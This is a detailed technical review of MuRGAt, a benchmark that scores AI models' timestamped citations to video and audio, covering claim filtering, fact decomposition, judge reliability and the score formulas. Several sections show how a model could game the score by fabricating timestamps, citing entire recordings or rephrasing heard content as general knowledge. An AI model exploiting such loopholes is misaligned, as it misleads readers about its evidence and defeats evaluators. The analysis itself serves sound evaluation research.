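A model could say that a man in a white T-shirt is speaking into a microphone, cite the right second, and receive a full score for a sentence that doesn't help answer the question. Wan and colleagues saw a similar problem with the models that can't process audio, and warn that these models' scores partly reflect well-cited visual details that are often irrelevant to the correct answer. Marked evidence exposes this problem because irrelevant items lower precision and missing ones lower recall.

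Marked evidence also penalises the two-minute citation of the engineer's remark, which a judge could pass.

Marked evidence seems better for short answers that depend on one clear moment, provided that the annotators look for repetitions. Several paragraphs of reasoning are hard to assess without a judge. A benchmark could also combine the two by accepting any citation that closely matches a marked segment and sending only the others to a judge. This would avoid most of the judging when models cite well, and a model would no longer fail for citing valid evidence that the annotators hadn't marked.

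## Separating verifiable claims from reasoning steps

Scoring a model's citations starts with deciding which sentences need a citation. Suppose a model uses five sentences to answer a multiple-choice question about a lecture. Four report what the lecturer says or what a graph shows, each with a correct citation. The fifth is "Therefore option B is wrong." No moment in the lecture shows this, so the model has no correct timestamp to cite.

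Wan and colleagues remove reasoning steps before they count citations. If every sentence needed a citation, a model that wrote four verifiable claims and one reasoning step would get credit for only four sentences out of five, even if it cited all four claims. It could reach five out of five by inventing a timestamp for the reasoning step. But the judge might reject that timestamp, in which case the model would still lose marks, and a reader who looked it up would find nothing to support the sentence.

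### What counts as verifiable

MuRGAt's instructions for human annotators count three things as verifiable: specific events in the picture or sound, details such as dates and locations, and the absence of an object. The judge model's instructions add on-screen text, quantities and visual attributes. Other statements need no citation:

- reasoning and remarks about the task, such as "Therefore, Option A is correct"
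- general knowledge and definitions, such as "Cars are vehicles"
- opinions and chat, such as "I hope this helps"

A mixed sentence counts as verifiable if any part of it is.

The rules seem to apply as follows to six sentences about a video in which a sales manager presents a chart. The chart has two bars, 20 million for 2024 and 40 million for 2025.

| Sentence | Verifiable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
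| The manager says that a second shop opened in May. | Yes | It reports speech. |
| The chart has no bar for 2023. | Yes | It reports an absence. |
| Bar charts compare quantities. | No | It is general knowledge. |
| Therefore option B is wrong. | No | It is an inference. |
| The 2025 bar is taller, so option B is wrong. | Yes | The first half describes the chart. |
| Sales doubled between the two bars. | Probably | It combines reading the chart with arithmetic. |

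The last sentence is hard to classify because the chart shows 20 and 40 but not the word "doubled". But it makes a specific claim about the chart, and anyone who sees both bars can do the division. Rashkin and colleagues' test of attribution allows small steps like this. "At this rate, sales will pass 100 million in 2027" also starts from the two bars, but it is a prediction that no frame of the video can verify. Many sentences fall between these two.

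If the judge rejects "sales doubled", the developer doesn't learn whether the model misread a bar or made an arithmetic mistake. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which presents a method for scoring reasoning about images, treats these as separate kinds of error. MuRGAt's annotators similarly split mathematical operations into separate facts. The split helps if the model writes that sales rose from 20 to 40 million and therefore doubled, but not if it gives only the result.

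The rule for mixed sentences can penalise a model for its style. Once "The 2025 bar is taller, so option B is wrong" passes the filter, a decomposition model splits it into two facts, and both keep the sentence's citation. The judge will probably reject the second because the chart doesn't mention option B. A model that put the same conclusion in a separate sentence would not be penalised. The human annotators avoided this problem by splitting sentences before deciding which facts were verifiable. Wan and colleagues use whole sentences in the automatic version because this costs much less and the judges' accuracy is similar.

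Claims that something is absent pose a different difficulty. One frame is enough to show that the chart has no bar for 2023, but only the whole recording can show that the manager never mentions costs. Both claims need a citation under the rules.

The judge also decides whether a sentence is verifiable without seeing the video. This usually works, because a sentence like "a red line crosses the graph" is verifiable whether or not it is true. It works less well for lectures, which are full of definitions. "Product costs include direct labour" looks like general knowledge, but if the lecturer says it, a student could check it by listening. If a model writes "The lecturer says that product costs include direct labour", the sentence clearly needs a citation, but it may not if the model leaves out "The lecturer says that". A model could therefore need fewer citations by presenting what it heard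 as common knowledge.

### How reliably people and judges apply the rules

The human annotators agreed on whether a fact was verifiable 73.7% of the time. This isn't very high if most facts are verifiable, since two people who each marked a random 84% or so of the facts as verifiable would agree just as often. Wan and colleagues thought most disagreements arose because one annotator missed a subtle claim, so they kept any fact that at least one annotator had marked. Requiring agreement would have removed 216 of these facts, or 15.2% of the data. If two people had annotated every fact, this share would equal the 26.3% disagreement rate, so presumably some facts had only one annotator. The rule makes sense if people mostly err by overlooking claims, but it also keeps any reasoning step that one annotator marked by mistake.

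Wan and colleagues then tested judge models on 580 human-labeled sentences. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on verifiable sentences and its accuracy on non-verifiable ones. A judge that labeled every sentence verifiable would score 50%. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 84.2%, when the prompt asked for its reasoning and then a verdict in a fixed format. GPT-5.2 came second with 83.9%.

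That ranking may depend on a single sentence. In a separate analysis, Wan and colleagues report that the annotators judged only 37 sentences non-verifiable. They don't say whether these are all the non-verifiable sentences in the test set, but if they are, the other 543 are verifiable. For a judge that gets *v* of the verifiable sentences and *n* of the non-verifiable ones right,

balanced accuracy = ½ (*v*/543 + *n*/37)

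One more correct verdict on a verifiable sentence adds 0.09 percentage points, but one more on a non-verifiable sentence adds 1.35. The gap between the top two judges is 0.3 points, so a different verdict on one "Therefore option B is wrong" could reverse their order. A judge that got about 84% of the 37 right would have a margin of error of roughly six points either way on its balanced accuracy. Ten of the other fourteen combinations of model and prompt are within six points of the best one. (All the judges saw the same sentences, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable than this suggests.)

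Because so few sentences are non-verifiable, even a good judge would discard many sentences it should keep. If the best judge were right about 84.2% of each kind, it would correctly set aside 31 non-verifiable sentences, such as reasoning steps, but also 86 verifiable ones. The automatic coverage scores still closely follow the human ones, so these mistakes probably affect cited and uncited sentences about equally.

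The 80 answers to multiple-choice questions contained only 37 non-verifiable sentences, which is also surprising, since nearly every answer must draw a conclusion somewhere. Perhaps the models often put the conclusion in the same sentence as an observation, which makes the sentence count as verifiable. Separating the two kinds of sentence made little difference to coverage in these answers. If a model had cited 60% of the 543 verifiable sentences and none of the others, counting all 580 would have lowered its coverage to about 56%.

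Of the 37 non-verifiable sentences, 3 had citations, an over-citation rate of 8%. With so few sentences, the true rate could be from about 2% to 22%. Models that add citations after writing the answer attach more of them to reasoning steps. Over-citation doesn't lower the MuRGAt-Score, because the filter removes these citations along with their sentences. Developers who want to measure it have to count it separately.

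### Selecting checkable claims in text

Fact-checking written answers raises the same problem. Checking every statement, as FActScore does, works for biographies because they consist almost entirely of facts. Other answers also contain advice, jokes and opinions, and a model loses marks unfairly when a fact-checker finds no evidence for "I am 1000% better". *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) proposed extracting only verifiable claims, defined as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as the time and place. Three raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with those from an extended version of FActScore's method and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. The number of claims also varied sensibly with the kind of writing, from 2.31 per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books to 0.03 in short stories. *Only Say What You Know*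 (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

VeriScore searches the web for evidence, so general knowledge counts as verifiable. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster version, gives Wikipedia as an example of a source that claims should be checkable against. "Paris is in France" is therefore verifiable under VeriScore, but MuRGAt's instructions use it as an example of a sentence that needs no citation. Whether a claim is verifiable depends on the source, so a developer can't simply reuse a text filter for recordings.

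*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, a method developed at Microsoft that handles sentences mixing verifiable and unverifiable content better than MuRGAt does. A language model rewrites each such sentence to keep only the verifiable part. For example, a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second keeps the number and loses "mind blowing". The same step would reduce "The 2025 bar is taller, so option B is wrong" to "The 2025 bar is taller", so the conclusion would never reach the judge with a citation attached.

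Claimify also gives the model the question and up to five sentences on either side of each sentence. This context matters for a phrase like "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice or a report of what a company did. If the context doesn't settle the meaning of a sentence, Claimify drops the sentence. That is sensible for fact-checking, but in a citation score, dropping such sentences would let a model avoid citations by writing vaguely.

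To test methods like these, Metropolitansky and Larson had annotators label 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.44 to 0.72 over two practice rounds with discussion. Where both annotators were confident, it reached 0.86. This suggests that people can learn to apply such rules fairly consistently, at least to text.

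Claimify recognised 93.9% of sentences with a factual claim and 88.3% of those without one, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 91%. VeriScore almost never kept a sentence it should have dropped, but it missed about a third of the sentences with claims, so its balanced accuracy was about 83%. The extended version of FActScore's method kept nearly every sentence and had a balanced accuracy of 53%. About 37% of the sentences in the final sample had no factual claim, so these results are based on far more negative examples than MuRGAt's. However, the annotators followed a definition chosen by Claimify's developers, one of whom also settled disagreements, so the comparison probably favours Claimify somewhat.

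### Wrong conclusions from well-cited facts

The main objection to leaving reasoning steps out of the score is that a model can cite its facts perfectly and then draw the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose a model writes that the lecture treats repulsive forces as positive, and that the curve is above zero at a certain distance, with an accurate citation for each. It then concludes, "Therefore the force at that distance is attractive." These facts imply that the force is repulsive, but the filter should remove the conclusion as a reasoning step, so the answer would still get a perfect MuRGAt-Score.

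MuRGAt measures citations, but Wan and colleagues also report answer accuracy, which often catches bad reasoning because a wrong inference tends to lead to a wrong answer. However, a model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by luck. *MINERVA* (Nagrani, Menon and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of 1,515 questions about videos, gives the example of a model that had to add up the numbers visible on an electrical connector. The model guessed which digits such connectors usually carry, added them to get 8, and then chose 348.34 as the closest option, which was correct. Accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, and a citation score would probably miss most of it too, because the model was relying on general knowledge and arithmetic.

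Another reply is that reasoning goes wrong less often than observation. For MINERVA, people rated 400 explanations by three models on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanations scored 0.77 for logic, in which Nagrani and colleagues include arithmetic, but only 0.625 for perception and 0.44 for finding the right time in the video. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in 1,002 written answers. Annotators judged 85% of 1,250 logical steps correct, but found full support in Wikipedia for only 44% of 1,979 factual steps. They checked at most three paragraphs per step, so they may have missed support elsewhere. The models in both studies are old, but a score that covers only observations probably did cover their larger source of error. Even so, a 15% error rate in logical steps is too high to ignore, especially when an answer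 contains several of them.

Reasoning can be checked separately from facts. Jacovi and colleagues label each step as factual, logical or both, and annotators judge a step that is both twice. They assume the facts are true when they judge the logic, and that the inference is right when they judge the facts. "Sales doubled between the two bars" would get one verdict on the reading of the chart and another on the arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The inference is valid, but the figure for Texas is wrong.

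Logical steps are hard to judge, even for people. Agreement among Jacovi and colleagues' annotators on these steps reached an alpha of only 0.46, and the automatic checkers they tried did particularly poorly on them. In MINERVA, Gemini 2.0 Pro served as a judge with access to a human-written explanation. Its ratings of timing had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings, but its ratings of logic had a correlation of only 0.17. Current models would probably do better.

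Some benchmarks compare a model's steps with a reference solution instead of judging the logic directly. *VCR-Bench* (2025) does this for videos and *MME-CoT* (2025) for images. *MME-CoT* sorts the steps into image descriptions, logical inferences and background information, much as MuRGAt's rules do. The drawback, as with evidence marked in advance, is that valid reasoning may differ from the reference.

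More recent methods test each inference against its own premises. *VERDICT* (2026) uses two checkers for questions about images. One is given the image and scores whether a step describes it correctly. The other is given only the question and the earlier steps, and lowers its score if the step needs an outside fact. This second checker should reject the conclusion about the attractive force without access to the video. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) has a second model answer the question using only the first model's written observations. If the second model fails, the method attributes the failure to the observations. The same test could be applied to MuRGAt to find bad reasoning. If another model reached the right answer from the cited facts alone, a wrong answer from the original model would suggest that its inference was at fault.

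*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) describes a text-only system that checks each reasoning step before the model writes the next one and sends back a correction if it finds a fault. In tests on 3,000 questions, this raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points over the strongest baseline, whereas having the models check their own steps lowered it slightly. But the system requires the source passages to directly support every step, so it does not allow for conclusions like "Therefore option B is wrong", and the errors it labels as logical are usually wrong relations between two things that the passages mention.

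The strictest test uses formal logic. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, examined 386 derivations in which people had listed the premises for each step. One step concludes that a monitor called LG34 costs less than its original price, from the premises that LG34 is in a lab and that every monitor in the lab costs less than its original price. A language model translated each conclusion into a logical formula, and a solver program checked whether it followed from the listed premises alone.

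Only 202 of the derivations, or 52.3%, passed. But when Ansari and Liza let the solver use all the premises of the problem, 191 of the 230 failed steps followed. The writers had usually reasoned correctly but listed the wrong premises or too few. Of the 39 steps that still failed, 21 had errors in reasoning, 11 in translation and 7 in the dataset.

MuRGAt could adopt this approach by having models cite earlier sentences for their conclusions, as in "Therefore the force is attractive (from sentences 1 and 2)". A judge could check these inferences from the text alone, which would take much less work than examining video. Ansari and Liza's results suggest that many failures would come from missing premises, so the judge should try again with all the earlier sentences before calling the reasoning wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) instead uses GPT-5 to find the earlier steps that each step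 relies on, so the model being tested doesn't have to list them. Either way, researchers would need many more examples of faulty conclusions to test the judge, since MuRGAt's annotated answers contain at most 37 sentences that are purely reasoning.

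## Splitting sentences into facts and keeping their citations

After removing the reasoning steps, MuRGAt splits each remaining sentence that has a citation into atomic facts. Suppose an answer about the sales video introduces the sales manager and then continues, "The video shows her pointing to the taller bar and saying that sales doubled (visual, 1:10; audio, 1:10-1:14)." In the method that Wan and colleagues use, a model deals with the pronoun first and does the rest in a second pass:

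1. The model replaces "her" with "the sales manager", so that the sentence makes sense by itself. Researchers call this decontextualization.
2. It removes "The video shows", which is about the recording and not about its content.
3. It splits the rest into "The sales manager points to the taller bar" and "The sales manager says that sales doubled".
4. It copies both citations to both facts, which is citation propagation.

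The last step is different if the answer puts each citation next to the claim it supports, as in "She points to the taller bar (visual, 1:10) and says that sales doubled (audio, 1:10-1:14)". The first fact then gets only the visual citation, and the second gets only the audio one.

When the model replaces pronouns, it may use information only from earlier sentences. If an answer says "A man enters" and then "The doctor sits", the first sentence must stay unchanged. Changing it to "The doctor enters" would add a detail that the answer hadn't yet given and that the cited frame might not show. The replacement should also be short, such as "the creature" rather than "the giant one-armed red creature".

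The splitting is fine-grained. One sentence in the instructions describes a man with long dreadlocks, in a pink shirt and a black vest, standing at a microphone. That sentence becomes five facts, including that a male character is present.

Removing introductory phrases can change what a sentence claims. The instructions list "The narrator states" as a phrase to remove, so "The narrator states that thousands of people marched" would become "Thousands of people marched". The judge then has to decide whether hearing the narrator say so is enough to support the claim. But in one of the instructions' examples, "The narrator says 'Hello'" becomes "A person says 'Hello'", which is still a claim about speech. A model could reasonably turn the sentence about the march into a claim about the march itself or about what someone said.

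### How well models do the splitting

Wan and colleagues tested five models on 635 sentences, each paired with a list of facts from human annotators. These are the results for two of the models:

| Method | Gemini 3 Pro: facts (F1) | Gemini 3 Pro: citations (%) | GPT-5.2: facts (F1) | GPT-5.2: citations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, one sentence at a time | 81.8 | 86.4 | 81.2 | 82.3 |
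| No decontextualization, one sentence at a time | 79.8 | 85.2 | 78.2 | 82.2 |
| Merged steps, one sentence at a time | 78.8 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 75.4 |
| Separate steps, whole response at once | 80.1 | 84.7 | 73.3 | 76.3 |

All five models scored highest when they did the steps separately and handled one sentence at a time. Combining steps or handling several sentences at once lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by only a few points but GPT-5.2's by up to eight. Wan and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash for their own pipeline to save money, as it scored almost as well as Pro (81.4 versus 85.3 for Pro).

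The F1 for facts depends on shared words. For two facts *a* and *b*, the overlap is

*o*(*a*, *b*) = 2 × (number of shared words) / (words in *a* + words in *b*)

For each fact the model wrote, a program finds the human-written fact that overlaps with it most. Precision is the average of these overlaps. Recall is calculated the same way, starting from the human-written facts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

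This measure is a poor guide to meaning. Suppose the human-written fact is "Repulsive forces are positive". A model that writes "Repulsive forces are negative" reverses the claim but scores 0.75 because three of the four words match. The correct paraphrase "Forces that push apart count as positive" scores only 0.36.

A model can also score fairly well without splitting sentences at all. If the human-written facts are "A man runs" and "A man jumps", the unsplit sentence "A man runs and jumps" gets an F1 of 0.75. Longer sentences are a better test, since the one about the man with dreadlocks would score only about 0.4 if left unsplit. But an F1 of 81.8 doesn't mean that 82% of the facts are right, and a difference of two or three points could come entirely from wording.

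*DecMetrics* (2025) compares meanings instead. One of its measures uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that the atomic facts, joined together, support the original claim. This should catch "negative" and accept the paraphrase. But an unsplit sentence always supports itself, so the measure must be combined with one that rewards splitting.

Another problem is that Gemini 3 Pro drafted the human-written facts before annotators edited them. The annotators spent an average of 36 seconds on each sentence and another 48 seconds settling differences. A sentence contained about 3.4 facts on average, so they probably left much of the wording alone. This gives Gemini 3 Pro an advantage on a measure that counts shared words, where it leads GPT-5.2 by only 0.6 points. The bias matters less when comparing methods within one model, so the case for separate steps is stronger than the case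 for any particular model.

The figures for citations are surprisingly low for a task that is mostly copying. A fact counts as correct only if it has exactly the same citations as its original sentence. Read literally, this rule penalizes a model for correctly dividing mid-sentence citations among the facts, but at most 3% of the 600 annotated sentences have several citations placed that way. For the rest, an ordinary program could remove the citations before the split and attach them to every fact afterwards without error, so it isn't clear why a language model should do this part.

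### Whether every fact should keep every citation

Copying a sentence's citations to all of its facts can penalise a model that cited correctly. In the sales example, the picture shows the manager pointing and the sound contains what she says. Each fact then has two citations but needs only one, so half the citations count as unnecessary. If the model had written two short sentences with one citation each, both citations would have counted as necessary.

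Martin and colleagues criticize older text measures for rewarding short sentences with a single claim. Splitting sentences into facts is meant to prevent this, but propagating a sentence's citations to its facts brings some of the problem back.

Wan and colleagues defend the rule with an analysis of the 600 sentences. Only 89 of them (14.8%) had more than one citation, and in 71 of those 89 (79.8%) the citations were together at the end. Annotators could give each fact only the citations relevant to it, but in all 71 cases they gave every fact the full set. Wan and colleagues conclude that the model used these citations to support the whole sentence.

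That conclusion is doubtful. The prompt requires citations at the end of the sentence, so their position is weak evidence of intent. It is also hard to believe that there were no exceptions among the 71 sentences, since Wan and colleagues' own example about repulsive forces includes a fact that the audio alone establishes. The annotators may have kept the drafts' citations, or left the matter for the later stage, when they marked which citations each fact needed.

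Wan and colleagues also argue that propagation doesn't affect the ranking of models, because every model put most of its multiple citations at the end of sentences. But about 21% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's sentences ended in several citations, compared with 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 4% for each of the two Qwen models. Any unfair penalty therefore falls mostly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it affects only precision, not recall.

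It might be better to ask for citations next to the claims they support. *ALiiCE* (2024) uses a sentence's grammar to divide it into claims and evaluates text citations by their position. The models it tested weren't good at placing citations this precisely, but newer ones may be better.

### How much context a fact needs

Decontextualization can make a true fact impossible to support from the cited segment. Suppose the fact is that "the sales manager" points to a bar, and the citation is to the frame at 1:10. That frame shows only a woman pointing to a bar. A caption may have given her job a minute earlier, but the judge receives only the cited segments, so a strict judge would reject the fact even though the model cited the right moment. This problem is probably worse for recordings than for text, because a few seconds of video often don't name the person shown, as a text passage usually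 would.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, describe two conflicting requirements for each fact. It needs enough context to have only one meaning (decontextuality), but it should contain as little extra information as possible (minimality). Among equally clear rewrites, they prefer the one that the most documents would support. For example, "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than a version with her date of birth, which many articles about her won't mention.

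Facts with too little context are more likely to be checked incorrectly. Gunjal and Durrett tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. With bare atomic facts, 68.7% of verdicts were correct, compared with 73.4% to 76.2% for three ways of adding context.

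Adding too much context also causes mistakes. In another experiment, a rewrite turned "The album was released in 2018" into a claim that a particular compilation album was released in 2018. Gunjal and Durrett had a model write an article that gave the date but didn't mention that the album was a compilation, so the rewritten fact failed verification even though the release date was right. After checking such cases by hand, they found that 1.7% of rewrites added unnecessary details that could cause this when the prompt discouraged additions, and 9.6% when the prompt was looser. At those rates, a MuRGAt answer with 26 facts would contain about 0.4 to 2.5 such rewrites.

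Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, propose giving the judge both versions of a fact and asking it to verify only the short one, using the longer one as context. For the sales video, the longer version would identify "she", and the judge would check only that "she" points to the taller bar. The manager's job would need evidence only for the sentence that introduces it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a similar method, in which the judge checks each atomic fact again with the full claim as context.

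The choice of method has a large effect on scores. *DnDScore* compared methods on the same set of model-written biographies. When the judge saw bare facts, 33.0% counted as supported. Splitting sentences and then adding context raised this to 46.0%, while adding context before splitting gave 44.6%. The figure was 61.5% when the judge received short facts from the second order together with the sentences rewritten with context. Most changed verdicts went from unsupported to supported, often because a name had replaced a pronoun, so bare facts probably make models look worse than they are.

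MuRGAt adds context to sentences before splitting them into facts, which can produce the same fact several times. If "Quentin Tarantino, an American filmmaker" replaces "he" in three sentences, the splitter may produce "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" three times. When Wanner and colleagues removed duplicates, the score for adding context first fell by 3.7 points, more than for any other arrangement using the same kind of judge. MuRGAt's rule of using the shortest clear replacement should help. Removing duplicates would be harder, because two copies of a fact may cite different moments, and each citation needs its own check.

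### How finer splitting changes a score

Splitting gives more weight to detailed sentences. Suppose an answer describes the man at the microphone in one sentence and gives the wrong title for his song in another. If the judge counted sentences, the answer would score 50%. Under MuRGAt's instructions, the description is split into five facts, so if all five are supported, the recall is 5/6, or 83%. Splitting the description into only two facts would give 2/3, or 67%.

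The wrong title may be the only part of the answer that matters to the question, and adding a description of the man's shoes could make the error count for even less. The weighting can also lower a model's score, because all five facts about the man have the same citation and one wrong timestamp could make all five fail. Coverage doesn't have this problem because it counts sentences.

Methods for splitting a sentence into facts can give very different results. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) includes a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and films that was split by hand into 15 facts, with separate ones for the month, day and year of his death. One automatic method produced five facts and kept the date whole. If only the year were wrong, the sentence would score 93% with the first list and 80% with the second.

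These differences can partly cancel out over many texts. Wanner and colleagues applied several splitting methods to biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models, and scored the results with FActScore's method. Across the splitting methods, the average number of facts per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average score from 24.1% to 35.3%. But the methods that produced the fewest and the most facts both scored 33.0%. The 24.1% score came from a method based on a grammar parser, which turned the phrase "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". Without that method, the scores ranged only from 33.0% to 35.3%.

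So bad splitting seems to distort average scores more than fine splitting does. Individual models' scores were more sensitive to the splitting method. GPT-4's biographies scored 51.1% with the finest method and 56.1% with another, and the ranking of two similar models, Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B, also changed with the method. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any fact that the original sentence doesn't support, which would remove "Rights are civil". MuRGAt could add this check easily because it needs only text.

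Counting small details separately can bring a score closer to human judgment. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) divides a claim such as "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into a core statement and two qualifiers, one for the date and one for the exclusion. A wrong year then makes only one of the three units wrong, but the judge still receives the whole claim. On 157 biographies, this method's scores differed from human ones by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model that ran it, compared with 9.2 to 10.1 points when each claim passed or failed as a whole. But the human scores were themselves proportions of atomic facts, which favours any method that counts small units.

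There may be no single best level of detail for splitting sentences. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who trained a splitter to suit its judge and found that the best level depended on the judge. In the *TriQua* experiments, strong models judged short claims slightly better without splitting them.

MuRGAt's recall would depend less on the splitter if it were averaged over the facts within each sentence first, and then over the sentences. The answer about the singer would score 50% however finely the splitter divided the description of his clothes. But a model could then put several doubtful claims into one long sentence and lose no more points than it would for a single false claim in a short one.

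## Testing cited segments and computing the score

After the split, the judge model receives one fact and its cited clips. It doesn't get the question, the rest of the answer or the rest of the recording.

The judge first checks whether all the cited clips together establish the fact. If they do, the judge then checks which of the clips are needed to establish it. Citation recall uses the first result and citation precision uses the second.

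Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about the lecture on forces. The sentence states that the lecture defines the convention "repulsive forces are positive", and it cites (audio, 0:42-0:46; visual, 0:45). It contains two facts: repulsive forces are positive, and the lecture defines a convention. Each fact keeps both citations, giving four fact-citation pairs. Together the clips establish both facts, so recall is 2/2, or 1.0. The first fact needs both clips, but the second needs only the audio, so three of the four pairs count and precision is 0.75.

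### From verdicts to a score

For a whole response, let *R*<sub>v</sub> be the set of verifiable sentences and *R*<sub>vc</sub> the set of those that carry at least one citation. Let *A* be the set of all atomic facts from the cited sentences, and *C*<sub>*a*</sub> the citations attached to the fact *a*. Let *s*(*a*) be 1 if the clips in *C*<sub>*a*</sub> together establish *a*, and 0 if they don't. Let *n*(*a*, *c*) be 1 if *a* needs the citation *c*, and 0 otherwise. Then:

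Coverage = |*R*<sub>vc</sub>| / |*R*<sub>v</sub>|

Recall = Σ *s*(*a*) / |*A*|, summed over the facts *a* in *A*

Precision = Σ Σ *n*(*a*, *c*) / Σ |*C*<sub>*a*</sub>|, summed over the facts *a* in *A* and the citations *c* in *C*<sub>*a*</sub>

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

MuRGAt-Score = Coverage × F1

Suppose the response about the lecture has five verifiable sentences and a conclusion, which the filter removes. The first sentence is the one about repulsive forces. Three others have one citation each, and the last has none.

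| Sentence | Facts | Facts supported | Fact-citation pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lecture defines repulsive forces as positive (two citations) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The curve starts above zero and then falls (one citation) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The lecturer says that the force is strongest at short distances and vanishes at 5 nanometres (one citation) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A red line marks the point where the curve crosses zero (one citation) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
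| The lecturer draws a second curve (no citation) | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 10 | 7 |

The lecturer gave a different distance and the line is blue, so two facts fail. Coverage is 4/5 = 0.80, recall is 6/8 = 0.75, and precision is 7/10 = 0.70. F1 is therefore (2 × 0.70 × 0.75) / 1.45 = 0.724, and the MuRGAt-Score is 0.80 × 0.724 = 0.579.

An unsupported fact lowers both recall and precision, because none of its citations can count as necessary. An unnecessary citation lowers precision once for every fact in its sentence. If the model added an unnecessary third citation to the first sentence, precision would fall to 7/12 and the score to 0.525.

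Wan and colleagues seem to score each response separately and then average the scores, so multiplying their average coverage by their average F1 doesn't give the published score. For Qwen3-VL-Instruct on Video-MMMU, the average coverage of 30.2% and the average F1 of 40.1 multiply to 12.1, but the published score is 17.5.

### Two meanings of "needed"

The human annotators and the automatic pipeline test differently whether a fact needs a citation. The annotators ticked only the clips that were strictly required to prove the fact. The pipeline gives the judge one clip at a time and asks whether that clip supports the fact by itself. When a fact has two citations, these tests can give opposite results:

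| Evidence | Strictly required | Enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each clip proves the whole fact | Neither | Both |
| Each clip proves half of the fact | Both | Neither |

In the example, the fact that repulsive forces are positive gets full precision. This would mean that neither clip was enough alone under the annotators' test, but that each was enough alone under the pipeline's test, perhaps because the narrator states the convention and the axis label shows it.

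The pipeline's test penalizes correct citations for facts that combine sound and picture. For example, if a narrator says "this curve is the repulsive one" while pointing at the graph, a model should cite both sound and picture for the claim. The judge would accept the two clips together but reject each one alone, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0. If the response contained no other facts, its F1 would be 0 despite perfect citations. Dropping one citation wouldn't help, because recall would then be 0 too.

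ALCE, the text benchmark, avoids this problem by treating a citation as irrelevant only if it cannot support the statement alone and removing it does not change whether the other citations support the statement. Both rows of the table would get full precision under this rule. The rule would require extra calls to the judge, but only for facts with more than one citation.

When a fact has a single citation, the judge's two questions amount to the same question, so precision and recall are equal. Only about 15% of the annotated sentences had more than one citation, so precision often adds little information beyond recall. On WorldSense, precision and recall were within six points of each other for all five models that process both picture and sound.

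### Wrong citations and missing ones

A model can sometimes raise its MuRGAt-Score by inventing a citation. Suppose the model in the worked example adds a made-up timestamp to its uncited sentence, "The lecturer draws a second curve", which contains one fact, and the judge rejects the citation. Coverage still rises to 1, while recall falls to 6/9 and precision to 7/11, which gives an F1 of 0.651. Because coverage is 1, the score is also 0.651, up from 0.579.

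The size of that gain depends on how many facts the sentence contains. A simpler case shows the general rule. If every verifiable sentence contains the same number of facts and every cited fact has one citation, precision and recall are both the share of cited facts that are supported. Multiplying this by coverage gives

MuRGAt-Score = supported facts / facts in all verifiable sentences, cited or not

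A wrong citation then gets the same score as a missing one, so when a model is uncertain where its evidence is, guessing can raise its score but not lower it.

For a reader, though, a wrong citation is probably worse than none, because she either spends time checking it or trusts the claim more than she should. Wan and colleagues multiply by coverage to stop a model from citing only a few easy sentences, and the formula does prevent that. A developer who also wants to discourage guessing could look at F1 separately, since the invented timestamp lowered it from 0.724 to 0.651.

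### Ranges that are too wide or too short

Precision counts citations without measuring how many seconds they cover, so it can miss the overly broad citations that Wan and colleagues intend it to catch. For the engineer's remark in the ten-minute council meeting, (audio, 7:12-7:16) and (audio, 0:00-10:00) both get full credit if the judge finds the evidence. One wide range can also score higher than several narrow ones. If a model cites three short ranges and only one contains the remark, its precision is 1/3, but citing one long range that covers all three raises it to 1.

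This lets a useless citation strategy score well. If a model ends every verifiable sentence with two citations to the whole recording, one for the picture and one for the sound, its coverage is 1. If a share *t* of its facts are true of the recording and each true fact needs only one of the two citations, then with a perfect judge, recall is *t*, precision is *t*/2 and F1 is 2*t*/3. When 90% of the facts are true, the score is 60 out of 100. The best model that Wan and colleagues tested on Video-MMMU scored 56.9.

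The tested models probably didn't do this, since the citations in the published examples cover a few seconds at most. But Wan and colleagues don't report the lengths of the cited ranges, and training a model to maximise the score could easily lead to long ones.

A real judge might miss the evidence in a long clip, which would somewhat penalise wide ranges. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) asked 17 models to choose the better of two answers about collections of related videos. Accuracy fell steadily as the collections grew from 1 hour to 100 hours. At 100 hours, the best judge was right 75.4% of the time, whereas people agreed with the intended choice in 93.0% of a sample. A ten-minute clip is much shorter, so the penalty is probably small, and it will shrink as judges improve.
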